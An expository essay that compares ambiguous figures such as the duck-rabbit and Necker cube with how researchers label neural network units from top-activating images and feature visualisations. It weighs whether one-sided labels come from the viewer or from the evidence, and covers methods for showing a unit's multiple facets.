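# Ambiguous figures and the human reading of neural network features

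## Ambiguous figures and pictures of neural features

An ambiguous figure is a picture that a viewer can see as more than one thing. Psychologists have studied such figures for over a century to observe how the visual system settles on an interpretation when the image alone does not determine one. Researchers who study artificial neural networks often look at pictures to work out what a part of a network responds to, and these pictures too may allow more than one interpretation.

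### Figures that reverse

The Necker cube, which the Swiss crystallographer Louis Albert Necker published in 1832, is a line drawing of a transparent cube. It has no depth cues, so either of two squares can be the front face, and the viewer seems to look at the cube from above or from below. Rubin's vase, which the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin devised around 1915, is a white vase between two black profiles that face each other. The vase and the faces share a border, which the viewer sees as the outline of whichever region they take as the figure, while the other region becomes shapeless background. The duck-rabbit is a drawing that can be seen as either animal, with the duck's bill forming the rabbit's ears. It first appeared anonymously in a German humour magazine in 1892, and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow wrote about it in 1899.

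All of these are multistable figures, which are unchanging pictures that a viewer can see in two or more ways, but only one at a time. A percept is what the viewer sees the picture as at a given moment, and a reversal is a switch from one percept to another. Strictly, a figure with exactly two percepts is bistable, but *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* notes that many authors use "bistable" and "multistable" interchangeably. In *The Aesthetic Appreciation of Multi-Stable Images*, Saracbasi and Hecht (2025) class the cube as ambiguous in depth, the duck-rabbit as ambiguous in its object, and the vase as ambiguous between figure and ground.

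Reversals happen spontaneously. Viewers can control them to some degree but cannot prevent them entirely, according to *What happens in the brain of meditators when perception changes*. Reversals also depend partly on what the viewer knows, and someone who has not been told that the figure can be seen in more than one way may never experience one.

Kornmeier, Wörner and colleagues (2017) point out in *A different view on the Necker cube* that both views of the cube are equally plausible physically, yet observers usually favour the view from above. The view an observer sees first therefore reveals something about the observer and is not evidence against the other view.

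### How people read a unit

A neural network for images passes a picture through layers of neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation. The unit is the part of the network that someone wants to interpret. It may be a single neuron, or it may be a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The feature is the pattern in the input to which the unit responds. A reading is a statement, by a person or an AI, of what a unit responds to, and a short written reading is a label. (The literature is looser than this. Some authors use "neuron", "unit" and "feature" for the same thing.)

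The basic procedure comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe interpreting artificial units as the same search for preferred stimuli.

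The simplest way to find such stimuli is to look through a dataset. A researcher runs the images through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and inspects those with the highest values, often the top nine. These are called the unit's top-activating examples. They are real photographs, so people recognise what is in them, but a photograph contains many things. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds strongly to a picture of a bird on a branch, a viewer cannot tell from the picture whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The problem can be worse in a network's early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports units there that are active in only a few small patches of an image, sometimes only one, so a viewer learns very little from the whole photograph. That paper therefore shows the patches on their own.

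The alternative is to make a picture. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to make a unit respond strongly. It is the solution to this problem:

x* = argmax over x of [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is an image, written as a list of its pixels' colour values, and f(x) is the unit's activation when the network receives that image. The regulariser R(x) is a penalty that is large for images that look unnatural. One common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. The number λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the activation. "Argmax over x" gives x*, the image that makes the whole bracket largest.

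Nobody can try every possible image, so a computer climbs towards a good one. It usually starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation and the penalty, and adjusts all the pixels a little:

new x = x + ε₁ ∂f/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

It then repeats the step many times, changing only the image and keeping the network's weights fixed. The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive numbers, and the ratio ε₂/ε₁ corresponds to λ. The climb ends at a local peak, which may not be the highest.

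Without the penalty R, the climb tends to end in noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees no pepper in it. At the other extreme, a penalty based on a learned model of real images gives photorealistic pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, warn that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the learned model. Every readable feature visualisation is a compromise between these extremes, and some of what the viewer sees in it comes from R.

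Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off. A search can return only images already in the dataset, while optimisation can produce images unlike anything natural. They also warn that if a researcher keeps every image above some threshold of activation, a slight change in the threshold can replace many of the images and make the unit appear to respond to something else. Their direct demonstration of this instability uses a two-dimensional toy model, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often it affects the interpretation of real networks.

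Some units are hard to give a single reading, however good the pictures are, because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. These units are called polysemantic. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises the common hypothesis that networks represent more features than a layer has neurons, and so store them as overlapping directions.

The usual response is to interpret directions in a layer's activations instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent each of the layer's activations using a few active directions from a large set. Its encoder computes how active each direction is, and its decoder uses those values to rebuild the original activations. Researchers train SAEs in the hope that these directions will be easier to interpret than neurons.

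An SAE changes which units people interpret, but people still interpret them from pictures. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied units taken from SAEs on six vision models. The SAEs for the five larger models each had 7,680 directions, with at most 38 active on any one image patch. For each unit, participants saw a feature visualisation, nine highly activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the unit responded. The heatmaps help settle questions such as whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch. Participants then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a response or wrote a short description of the feature. The description task is close to what an interpretability researcher does when labelling a unit.

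### Baseball or stripes

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert illustrate how one set of images can support two readings. For several units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, they set dataset examples beside optimised images. The caption for unit 6 in layer mixed4a reads "Baseball—or stripes?", and the one for unit 240 in the same layer reads "Animal faces—or snouts?"

Someone who saw only the photographs for unit 6 could reasonably label it "baseballs" or "stripes". The photographs support both labels equally well, because a baseball's rows of stitching resemble stripes. Telling snouts from faces is harder, because a snout is part of a face and ordinary photographs rarely show one without the other. More photographs of the same kind would not help in either case. A separating stimulus would help. This is an input for which the two readings predict different responses from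 the unit, such as a striped shirt or an animal's face with the snout covered.

Everything in the optimised image is there because it raised the activation or lowered the penalty, whereas a photograph includes whatever was in front of the camera. For that reason, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert hold that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. This is a good reason to take "stripes" seriously, but it isn't proof. One optimised image shows one way of exciting the unit strongly, and baseballs might excite it for some further reason that the image leaves out.

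### Three kinds of ambiguity

The duck-rabbit is an obvious comparison for unit 6, and a slightly misleading one. "Ambiguous" covers at least three situations here.

In the first case, the picture itself looks like two things. It is correct to see the duck-rabbit as either a duck or a rabbit, and no further fact about the drawing would make only one of them right. *Perceptual Phenomena Cannot Be Approached from a Single Perspective* illustrates this with an invented story in which someone finds Rubin's lost diary and learns that he meant to draw only a vase. It would still be wrong to conclude that the vase is really in the figure and the faces are not. Synthetic images can be ambiguous in this way too. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) describes a graded series of them, made by having an image generator blend the descriptions "duck" and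 "rabbit". A feature visualisation could be ambiguous in the same way by accident, and two people could then see different things in it without either being careless.

A unit that responds to two kinds of input is a different matter, because each picture may be clear. The standard example is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The paper rules out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the visualisations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A full description therefore has to list what the unit responds to. "Cats" alone is a one-sided reading, which fits the evidence shown but leaves out another valid reading. Even specialists have listed different things for this unit. The 2017 article described it as responding to two types of animal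 face, cats and foxes, and to car bodies. The 2020 article dropped the foxes and added cat legs, although Olah and Schubert worked on both. The difference may be only loose wording, but it is a reminder that the list is itself an interpretation.

The same evidence can also fit two hypotheses when only one of them is true. Suppose that unit 6 responds to stripes of any kind, and to baseballs only because of their stitching. "Baseballs" is then the wrong account of the feature, even though it fits every photograph shown. A person can keep both hypotheses in mind at once and decide between them with a stimulus for which they predict different responses. Neither is possible with the two percepts of the duck-rabbit.

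It can be hard to tell which situation applies to a real unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, describes a neuron whose synthetic image looked like a mixture of a scuba diver and a turtle. Its fifteen top-activating images included divers and turtles, but also whales and sharks, and the paper suggests that "something underwater" might be the best description. The neuron may respond to divers and several kinds of animal, or to underwater scenes regardless of what they contain. The paper leaves this open and adds that its explanations do not exclude one another. The neuron's responses to a photograph of a turtle on a beach and one of an empty stretch of seabed would be more informative than another fifteen top-activating images.

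### The question

When people interpret a unit from pictures, do they settle on one reading even when several are valid, and if so, what is at fault? Here, "lock-in" means settling on one reading and failing to find another that the same evidence supports.

On one view, a one-sided reading of a unit is the viewer's fault, because someone who finds a reading that works then doesn't see the others, even when the evidence for them is on the screen. On a second view, the fault is in the evidence. A unit may have several facets, meaning different-looking kinds of input that activate it, and a handful of top-activating examples or one optimised image may show only one of them, so even a careful viewer could not find the rest. On a third view, a reading is a hypothesis, and using it to predict the unit's responses to new inputs will reveal whether it is one-sided.

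Each of these views combines work from psychology and interpretability, and few authors argue for any of them in exactly this form. Olah and colleagues come fairly close to the third in *Zoom In*, where they propose studying networks empirically and requiring claims about them to be falsifiable.

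## The case that a viewer settles on one reading and misses the others

If one-sided readings are the viewer's fault, a person must be able to look at the evidence for a second reading and still miss it. Psychologists have shown something close to this with ambiguous figures. Anyone who knows the duck-rabbit was probably told what to look for when they first saw it, so it is easy to overlook how much the explanation helps. The experiments compare informed viewers with uninformed observers, who do not know that a figure can be seen in more than one way.

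### Viewers who did not know

The psychologist Irvin Rock and several colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments. Girgus, Rock and Egatz (1977) showed people a series of drawings that included Rubin's vase and a figure that looks like either a hallway or a pyramid. They told participants that people might describe the drawings in more than one way, but did not mention reversal. Every five seconds the experimenter tapped a pencil, and the participant said what they saw. *Satiation or availability?* (Horlitz and O'Leary, 1993) reports that half of these participants reversed the figures within one minute and 65% within three. The others in the three-minute test answered the tap about 36 times without reporting the second reading.

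The experimenters then explained that the figures were reversible and showed everyone both percepts. Horlitz and O'Leary report that all the participants now saw the figures reverse within 30 seconds. Zhang (2022), in *We Don't Need to Know What We See*, gives a lower figure of at least 80%, but informed and uninformed viewers differ widely in both accounts.

Rock and Mitchener (1992) had people describe what they saw during 30 seconds of viewing. According to Wimmer's *Children's Perception and Understanding of Ambiguous Figures* (2007), only a third of uninformed participants reversed. After learning what the alternatives were, most participants went from no reversals to one every four or five seconds.

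A viewer may know that a figure is ambiguous but have to find the alternative unaided. Rafetseder, Schuster and colleagues (2019) treat this as a separate level between knowing nothing and knowing both percepts in *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures*. Rock, Hall and Davis (1994) measured all three levels in a preliminary experiment with a figure like the Necker cube. Half of the viewers with no information reversed it, compared with 63% of those who knew only that it was reversible. When the experimenters told this second group what the alternative was, 94% reversed it.

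Rafetseder and colleagues cite Girgus, Rock and Egatz as finding a rate of about 50% at the intermediate level, whereas Horlitz and O'Leary count the same participants as naive. The instructions probably explain the disagreement, because people who expect drawings with more than one description have some relevant knowledge, but less than people who have heard of reversal.

A person labelling a unit is rarely fully informed. An experimenter can show a participant both percepts of a figure because the experimenter already knows them, but if somebody already knew both readings of a unit, nobody would need to label it. A labeller can at most know that some units have several readings, as anyone who has read *Zoom In* does. In the experiment by Rock, Hall and Davis, general knowledge of this kind added 13 percentage points, and specific knowledge added another 31.

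Even viewers who know both readings of a figure may not see it reverse if they are busy with another task. In another experiment, Rock, Hall and Davis taught every participant both readings of the figures, then showed an ambiguous figure to one eye and a random pattern to the other. This produces binocular rivalry, in which the viewer sees the two pictures in alternation. One group had to report which picture dominated and what they were seeing. A control group saw the same pairs but was told to treat the rivalry as a distraction and report what they saw in the ambiguous figures. Afterwards the experimenters interviewed participants, using unambiguous versions of the figures, to catch any reversals they had seen but not mentioned. Wimmer reports that 20% of the first group reversed, against 93% of the controls.

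Of these results, this one comes closest to a specialist's situation. An interpretability researcher may know that units can be polysemantic, but the task is to write a label, and a reading that fits all nine photographs completes it. Looking for a second reading is a separate task that the researcher has to decide to take on. That decision isn't strictly necessary, since one participant in five reversed without it.

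### What the viewer saw last

If a viewer tends to keep the first reading, the source of that reading matters a good deal. Leeper (1935) and Epstein and Rock (1960) showed people an unambiguous version of a figure immediately before the ambiguous one. The viewers then saw the ambiguous figure the way the earlier picture had suggested.

The earlier picture can influence what a viewer sees even if it isn't a version of the same figure. Bugelski and Alampay (1961) used a drawing that can be seen as either a man or a mouse, and viewers who had just seen a series of pictures of people tended to see the man. Bruner and Minturn (1955) used a broken letter B that can also be read as the number 13, and viewers were more likely to read it as 13 after a run of numbers.

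Context from outside the laboratory can also influence which reading a viewer sees. *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?* describes a Swiss study by Brugger and Brugger (1993), who showed the duck-rabbit to children and adults either around Easter or in October. At Easter, people tended to see a rabbit without having been shown one first, presumably because they had the Easter bunny in mind.

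A viewer's wishes can also affect which reading they report. *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* cites experiments in which observers more often reported whichever percept the experimenters had linked to a reward, though they may not have seen it more often. A researcher who hopes to find a particular feature in a network has a similar incentive.

Suppose a researcher has just labelled several units that respond to balls and comes to unit 6, the baseball-or-stripes unit in GoogLeNet. The experiments on context suggest that this researcher will read "baseballs", and that a colleague who has spent the morning on texture units will read "stripes". Neither would be aware of having chosen. If this is right, two people who work through the same units in the same order may agree partly because of the order, and their agreement would be weaker evidence for the label than it appears.

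But earlier exposure sometimes has the opposite effect. Wimmer describes experiments by Long, Toppino and Mondin (1992) in which a short look at an unambiguous version made people see the same reading in the ambiguous figure, while a long look made them see the other one. So a researcher who had stared at balls for long enough might be more inclined to notice the stripes.

Horlitz and O'Leary doubt that long exposure does this by itself. They had participants look at one version of a figure-ground pattern for a minute before the ambiguous version appeared. Some participants knew the patterns from earlier in the session, and one group counted flashing lights in the middle of the picture instead of attending to it. Only people who knew the patterns and attended to them showed results resembling the usual effect of long exposure. In a second experiment, people who imagined the alternative during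 that minute gave results comparable to those of people who saw both versions. Horlitz and O'Leary conclude that long exposure gives an informed viewer time to bring the alternative to mind.

Wimmer has a reasonable objection to the choice of stimulus. No figure-ground pattern can be entirely unambiguous, since the outline of a vase still has the two faces on either side of it. These patterns may therefore be bad at producing the long-exposure effect. But an earlier experiment by Horlitz (1988), which also used content and perspective figures, supports the same conclusion. Uninformed viewers tended to see the ambiguous figure the same way as the picture before it, while informed viewers more often saw the alternative. The difference was significant for the content and figure-ground figures and just short of significance for the perspective figure (p = 0.09). A labeller who does not know a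 unit's second reading is in a similar position to the uninformed viewers.

### Looking for longer

Looking at the pictures for longer might help a viewer find a second reading. Whether this should work depends on why figures reverse, and psychologists have two main explanations.

One explanation for reversals is neural fatigue, which Wolfgang Köhler proposed in the 1940s. While a viewer sees a figure one way, the brain areas that support this percept tire, until the fresher areas behind the other percept take over. When those tire, the original percept returns, but its areas have not fully recovered, so it lasts for less time. The alternation speeds up until it reaches a roughly constant rate. In support of this account, viewers report more reversals as the minutes pass, and the rate falls back after a rest or when the figure moves to another part of the visual field. If fatigue fully explains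 reversals, a viewer only needs to keep looking, because the second percept will appear even if no one has mentioned it.

In the other account, which is top-down, the viewer has to know or suspect that an alternative exists and then do some mental work to reach it. Rock and his colleagues thought this work included forming a mental image of the alternative and imposing it on the drawing. In keeping with this, Reisberg (1983) found that people took longer to reach their first reversal if they had to count backwards at the same time. On this account, extra time helps only by giving the viewer more chances to suspect that there is something else to see.

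Long, Toppino and Kostenbauder (1983), in *As the cube turns*, tested the fatigue and learning accounts with the shadow of a rotating Necker cube, which seems to change direction whenever it reverses. One hundred students watched for six two-minute periods with rests in between, and 30 of them came back for three more weekly sessions. Reversals became more frequent within each period, as both accounts predict. They also became more frequent from period to period and from week to week, which looks like learning, since ordinary fatigue would not last a week. But people who counted the reversals of two cubes at once reported no fewer for each cube than people who counted only one, although a process that makes one decision at a time should have slowed down. Long and colleagues concluded that both fatigue and learning contribute to reversals.

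However, all of those students had practised reversing the cube before the experiment began, so the results concern how often people alternate between two percepts they already have. Long and Toppino (2004), in *Enduring Interest in Perceptual Ambiguity*, separate this from a viewer's ability to get more than one percept from the figure at all. Lock-in concerns only that ability. A labeller who has seen both readings of a unit can write both down, even if they rarely switch between them.

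The best evidence on how viewing time affects the first reversal still comes from Girgus, Rock and Egatz. In their tests, two more minutes of viewing raised the share of uninformed people who reversed from 50% to 65%, a much smaller gain than a sentence of explanation produced. Longer viewing may help even less if the viewer keeps looking away. *Stable perception of visually ambiguous patterns* (2002) reports that alternation slows, and can stop altogether, when an experimenter repeatedly removes the picture and brings it back. Someone who glances at a unit's images, types a few words and glances back is doing something similar, so the second glance may bring back the old percept even if it feels like a fresh look.

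It is also doubtful that fatigue could help a labeller. The viewer sees the photographs in much the same way whether the hypothesis is "baseballs" or "stripes", so there may be no percept for fatigue to weaken. The labeller would then have only deliberate effort to bring up the alternative, and would be worse off than someone looking at the Necker cube. This also makes it less clear how much we can learn about labelling from experiments on figures.

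### Viewers who reversed anyway

Later experiments show that people can see an ambiguous figure reverse without knowing that it is ambiguous. Rock and Mitchener had concluded that this knowledge was necessary.

The early studies by Girgus, Rock and Egatz and by Rock and Mitchener tested the same people before and after informing them. By the second test, participants had also spent time with the figures, which may have made reversals easier. *Seeing reversals in ambiguous images* (Kosegarten and Kose, 2014) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 190 participants to an informed or an uninformed group. Each person saw six ambiguous and six unambiguous images. The informed group was again significantly more likely to see reversals, but knowledge was neither necessary nor sufficient, since uninformed participants reversed most of the images spontaneously and some informed participants failed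 to reverse all six.

A defender of Rock's position can reply that these "uninformed" adults were not really naive. Ambiguous figures appear in many books and puzzles, and Doherty and Wimmer suggest in *Children's understanding of ambiguous figures* that adults who reverse without help may have seen such figures before. Young children are a better test because they are unlikely to have seen them. Rock, Gopnik and Hall (1994) asked uninformed children aged three to five to look at figures such as the duck-rabbit for a minute, and none of them reversed. Mitroff, Sobel and Gopnik (2006) tested children aged five to nine. Most of these children also failed to reverse spontaneously, as Rafetseder and colleagues note, but some succeeded.

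The results for children partly support both sides. They show that a viewer can find a second percept without help, but that this is uncommon at an age when experience cannot help much. They are less useful as a guide to adults, because children under about four often fail to reverse a figure even after someone has shown them both percepts, so part of their difficulty is not a lack of information. Wimmer attributes it to abilities that develop between three and five: understanding that one picture can represent two things, suppressing the current interpretation, and forming an image of the other.

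Zhang's experiment is the most serious challenge to the view. Zhang suspected that earlier experimenters had hinted to participants that the drawings were ambiguous, because someone who has to keep saying what a drawing looks like may guess that the answer is supposed to change. Zhang instead used an animation of 600 dots that looks like a transparent rotating sphere. Nothing in it determines which surface is in front, so a viewer can see it turn in either direction. The sphere also tilted slowly on the screen, and participants pressed a key to show which quarter of the screen the front dots were moving towards. Because of the tilt, the right answer sometimes changed even for someone who saw no reversals, so the task gave no hint that the sphere was ambiguous.

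Zhang recruited 800 students online and kept 472 after checking that they had followed the instructions. Of the 229 uninformed participants, 223 (97.4%) experienced a reversal within the first 30 seconds of viewing. Over three minutes, the uninformed participants averaged 32.9 reversals and the informed participants 39.9. This difference was statistically reliable but small compared with the variation among individuals. A randomly chosen informed participant would have a higher reversal rate than a randomly chosen uninformed one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean that the information had no effect. The published version, *Modest effect of knowledge on bistable perception of structure-from-motion* (Zhang and Brascamp, 2022), reaches the same conclusion.

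This result has two weaknesses. First, more than half of the uninformed group (135 people) said afterwards that they had thought the display was ambiguous, so many of them were not naive. But the other 94 averaged 28.8 reversals, which makes it hard to attribute the result to prior knowledge. Second, Zhang kept everyone who scored at least 60% for accuracy, although random pressing would be right about half the time because two of the four keys were possible answers at any moment. Some of the recorded reversals may therefore be careless key presses, though it is hard to believe that this accounts for 223 of the 229 people.

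Zhang doubts that a rotating sphere is a good model for the duck-rabbit, noting that people who reverse one rotating stimulus quickly tend to reverse others quickly, while their rates for rotating and static figures correlate weakly or not at all. Zhang also suggests why knowledge might matter more for figures with ambiguous content. Viewers see both directions of the sphere without searching for them, but the alternatives in a content figure may not be very striking, and the viewer may have to look for them. Rock, Hall and Davis showed uninformed people an outline that could be a chef or a dog, depending on its orientation. They showed it first in a neutral orientation, and later in a different colour and at an angle that favoured one of the readings. Only 14% recognised it as something they had seen before.

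If Zhang is right about this, the sphere is weaker evidence against lock-in than it first seems. With pictures of a unit, the question is about content, and the second reading is often less striking. Few people looking at nine photographs of baseballs would find their attention drawn to stripes.

Rafetseder and colleagues showed people a drawing of one animal that turned into another over 15 pictures, with a classic ambiguous figure as the eighth. Participants knew that the animal would change, but not what it would become, which puts them at the intermediate level of information. The 76 adults named the new animal at picture 8.4 on average, almost as soon as the drawing favoured it. Children aged three to five kept naming the first animal until about picture 12. So adults who expect a change give up their first reading promptly once the evidence starts to favour another. This result is more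 encouraging for labellers, but a fixed set of top-activating examples does not gradually change to favour a second reading as the drawings did.

Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Rock's. A viewer who does not know of a second percept is less likely to find it, but the disadvantage ranges from almost nothing for the rotating sphere to large for some static drawings.

### From figures to features

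With that correction, the argument that people who interpret units are subject to lock-in runs as follows.

1. Many viewers who do not know that a static figure has a second percept fail to find it, although the picture contains everything they need.
2. Nearly all of them find it once someone tells them what it is, so their failure was not due to the picture.
3. What a viewer has recently seen, or has in mind, influences which percept comes first.
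4. A person labelling a unit does not know whether it has a second valid reading, and usually nobody can tell them what it would be.
5. **Not tested by any of these experiments:** people settle on a reading of a unit's pictures in much the same way as they settle on a percept of a figure.
6. Therefore, people who label units from pictures will often settle on one reading, influenced by what they have recently seen, and miss others that the same pictures support.

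The first three premises have experimental support, with the reservations above about how much the effects vary between figures. The fourth describes the labeller's situation and is hard to dispute. The argument depends almost entirely on the fifth. No participant in these studies looked at a set of photographs and said what they had in common, or had to explain what a unit responds to.

How plausible the fifth premise seems depends partly on how one explains reversal. Some top-down theorists describe reversal as trial and error, in which the viewer tries out answers to the puzzle of what the drawing shows. Labelling a unit is a puzzle of that kind, and a person who has solved it once has little reason to solve it again. If reversal is mostly caused by fatigue, labelling resembles it much less.

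Unlike a viewer of the duck-rabbit, a labeller can consider both readings together, which counts against the premise on any account. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this with unit 6, but they knew the field well and had an optimised image next to the photographs to suggest the second reading. Someone with only the photographs might have written just "baseball", and it would then be unclear whether the omission was due to the person or the photographs.

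## The case that the picture, not the viewer, leaves readings out

Labellers would still write some one-sided labels even if they had none of the weaknesses described above, expected every unit to have several readings and weighed them all fairly. If a unit responds to two kinds of image but all nine photographs on the screen show the same kind, such a labeller will still write a one-sided label, because nothing on the screen supports the other reading. Warning labellers about lock-in would not help. They would need better evidence, or units with only one facet. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert similarly warn that their own pictures, even when they are genuine examples of a feature, can mislead by showing only one facet of it.

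### A unit with two peaks

A made-up unit shows how this happens. Let its activation be f(x) = max(g₁(x), g₂(x)), where g₁ measures how well the image x fits the first facet and g₂ how well it fits the second. A real image has many thousands of pixel values, but suppose that x is a single number and that

g₁(x) = 10 − x²

g₂(x) = 9 − (x − 6)²

The first facet peaks at x = 0 with an activation of 10, and the second at x = 6 with an activation of 9. The two curves cross at about x = 3.08, where the activation is only 0.5.

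Without a regulariser, gradient ascent (the climb that produces a feature visualisation) moves x in whichever direction raises f. At x = 2 the slope is −4, so x falls towards 0. At x = 5 the slope is +2, so x rises towards 6. Every start below 3.08 ends at the first facet and every start above it ends at the second, so a single run returns only one facet. A perfect optimiser would also return only one, because it would return x = 0 every time.

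Restarting from different random images may not turn up both facets. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* cites earlier work by Erhan and colleagues in which different random starts usually led to the same final image. In the made-up unit, this would happen if random noise always fell on the same side of 3.08.

Photographs have the same problem for a different reason. Every image within a distance of 1 from x = 0 scores above 9, which no image of the second facet can do. If the dataset contains nine images that close to x = 0, they fill all nine places on the screen, even if thousands of photographs of the second facet score just below 9.

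Starting from a mixture of the two facets may not show a viewer both. The average of the two peaks is x = 3, where the activation is 1, and the climb from there leads to x = 0, which is the first facet. A real image has many regions, however, and most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* maximise a whole channel, which is a set of neurons that respond to the same feature at different positions. Suppose the computer maximises the sum of f over two regions, and an averaged starting image has x = 2 on the left and x = 4 on the right. The left side then climbs to the first facet and the right side to the second, for a total of 19 out of a possible 20. The finished picture is a patchwork in which a viewer may recognise neither facet.

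Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suspected that earlier methods mixed facets in roughly this way. But when they tested averaged starts in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, blends were uncommon. They took pairs of photographs from different facets of a class, such as ostrich heads against the sky and distant ostriches on grass, and started a climb from each of eight intermediate mixtures. The climb usually produced one facet or the other. With a stuffed pepper and a cut-open pepper, it produced neither, and seemed to produce a whole pepper instead. A viewer is therefore more likely to see one clear facet than a confusing mixture. This is arguably worse, because the viewer can't tell from a clear picture that anything is missing.

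### Two early remedies

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's solution was to choose the starting images more carefully. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect images that activate the unit. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", these are all of the roughly 1,300 training images in the class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate it most.
2. Run each image through the network and record the activations of one layer as a summary of its content. For output units this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
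3. Shorten each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, which places similar images near each other on a map.
4. Divide the map into clusters (ten for the output units) with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres.
5. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
6. Start gradient ascent from each of these averages.

For the made-up unit, this means starting one climb near 0 and another near 6. Averaging images within a cluster works because the average keeps their shared colour scheme and general layout. The results could differ strikingly. The "grocery store" unit, for example, produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but the facets became more varied in later layers.

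The method has limits, some of which *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* acknowledges. A researcher has to choose the number of clusters, and nobody knew how to find the true number of facets. For some hidden neurons, optimization runs that started from images as different as a photocopier and a truck produced the same yellow dog. A cluster of similar images also need not correspond to a facet of the unit. One cluster of bell peppers included stuffed ones, but the picture made from it did not properly show stuffing, perhaps because the unit responds only weakly to it.

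Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged that this approach had limited success. In *Feature Visualization* they instead optimise several images together and reward them for being different. They begin by summarising each image in a Gram matrix, an idea from software that copies the style of a painting:

G[i, j] = Σ over positions (u, v) of layer[u, v, i] · layer[u, v, j]

Here layer[u, v, i] is the activation of channel i at position (u, v). The entry G[i, j] is large when channels i and j are strongly active in the same places. Because the sum covers every position, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they are. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images, a and b:

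C = − Σₐ Σ_b≠a [vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖]

Here vec(G) is the matrix G written as one long list. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The computer maximises C and the activations together.

Suppose it makes two images of the made-up unit and gives C a weight of μ. If both images are identical pictures of the first facet, the total is 20 − 2μ, because the sum counts the pair twice. If each image shows a different facet and their Gram matrices have nothing in common, the total is 10 + 9 = 19. The second total is higher whenever μ is greater than 0.5, and the viewer then sees both facets.

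But two pictures of the first facet with very different backgrounds could also have a similarity near 0. Their total would be close to 20, which beats 19, so the computer can satisfy the diversity term with differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the term sometimes made unrelated details such as eyes appear, and their images of a unit that responds to balls did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

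The best example of a correction is unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a. A single optimised image shows eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might reasonably think the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images include some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggests that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon that looked like dog fur. An open-minded viewer could have thought of fur from the first image, but would have had no reason to prefer that reading.

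### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods stay closer to real images. *VITAL* (2025) describes one that makes a synthetic image's activations resemble those of real images. For a unit inside the network, the method cuts training images into patches and picks 50 that activate the unit strongly, each from a different photograph. It sorts each channel's activations for these patches by size and averages the sorted lists. It then adjusts the synthetic image until the image's sorted activations match the average at several layers, giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response.

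*VITAL* separates the facets of a polysemantic unit by clustering 1,000 patches and making a picture for each cluster. For channel 909 of ResNet50, an image classifier, a picture from the older method MACO mixed whatever activated the channel. *VITAL* has separate pictures of a mattress and a race car for that channel, and of a burrito and a dog's body for channel 485. People also seem to understand *VITAL*'s pictures better. In a test with 42 participants and nine internal neurons, they answered correctly 95% of the time with *VITAL*'s pictures and 89% with MACO's.

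But these facets come from clusters of dataset images, as they did in 2016, so the method cannot show a facet that the dataset lacks. The reference images also strongly affect the result. For output units, adding 20 images from other classes to the references lowered the accuracy with which CLIP, a separate model of images and text, classified the visualisations, from 67% to 47%.

Zhou and colleagues propose giving up the search for a single best image. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws a sample of images from the distribution

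q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how strongly the sample favours high activations. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, stands in for p. At each step, the method also nudges the picture in the direction that raises s.

This should help with facets if β is small. Suppose images of the made-up unit's two facets are equally common. The ratio of first-facet to second-facet images in the sample is then about exp(β · (10 − 9)), or e^β. With β = 1, the ratio is 2.7 to 1, and a set of four images would miss the second facet about 29% of the time. With β = 5, the ratio is 148 to 1, and the second facet almost disappears again.

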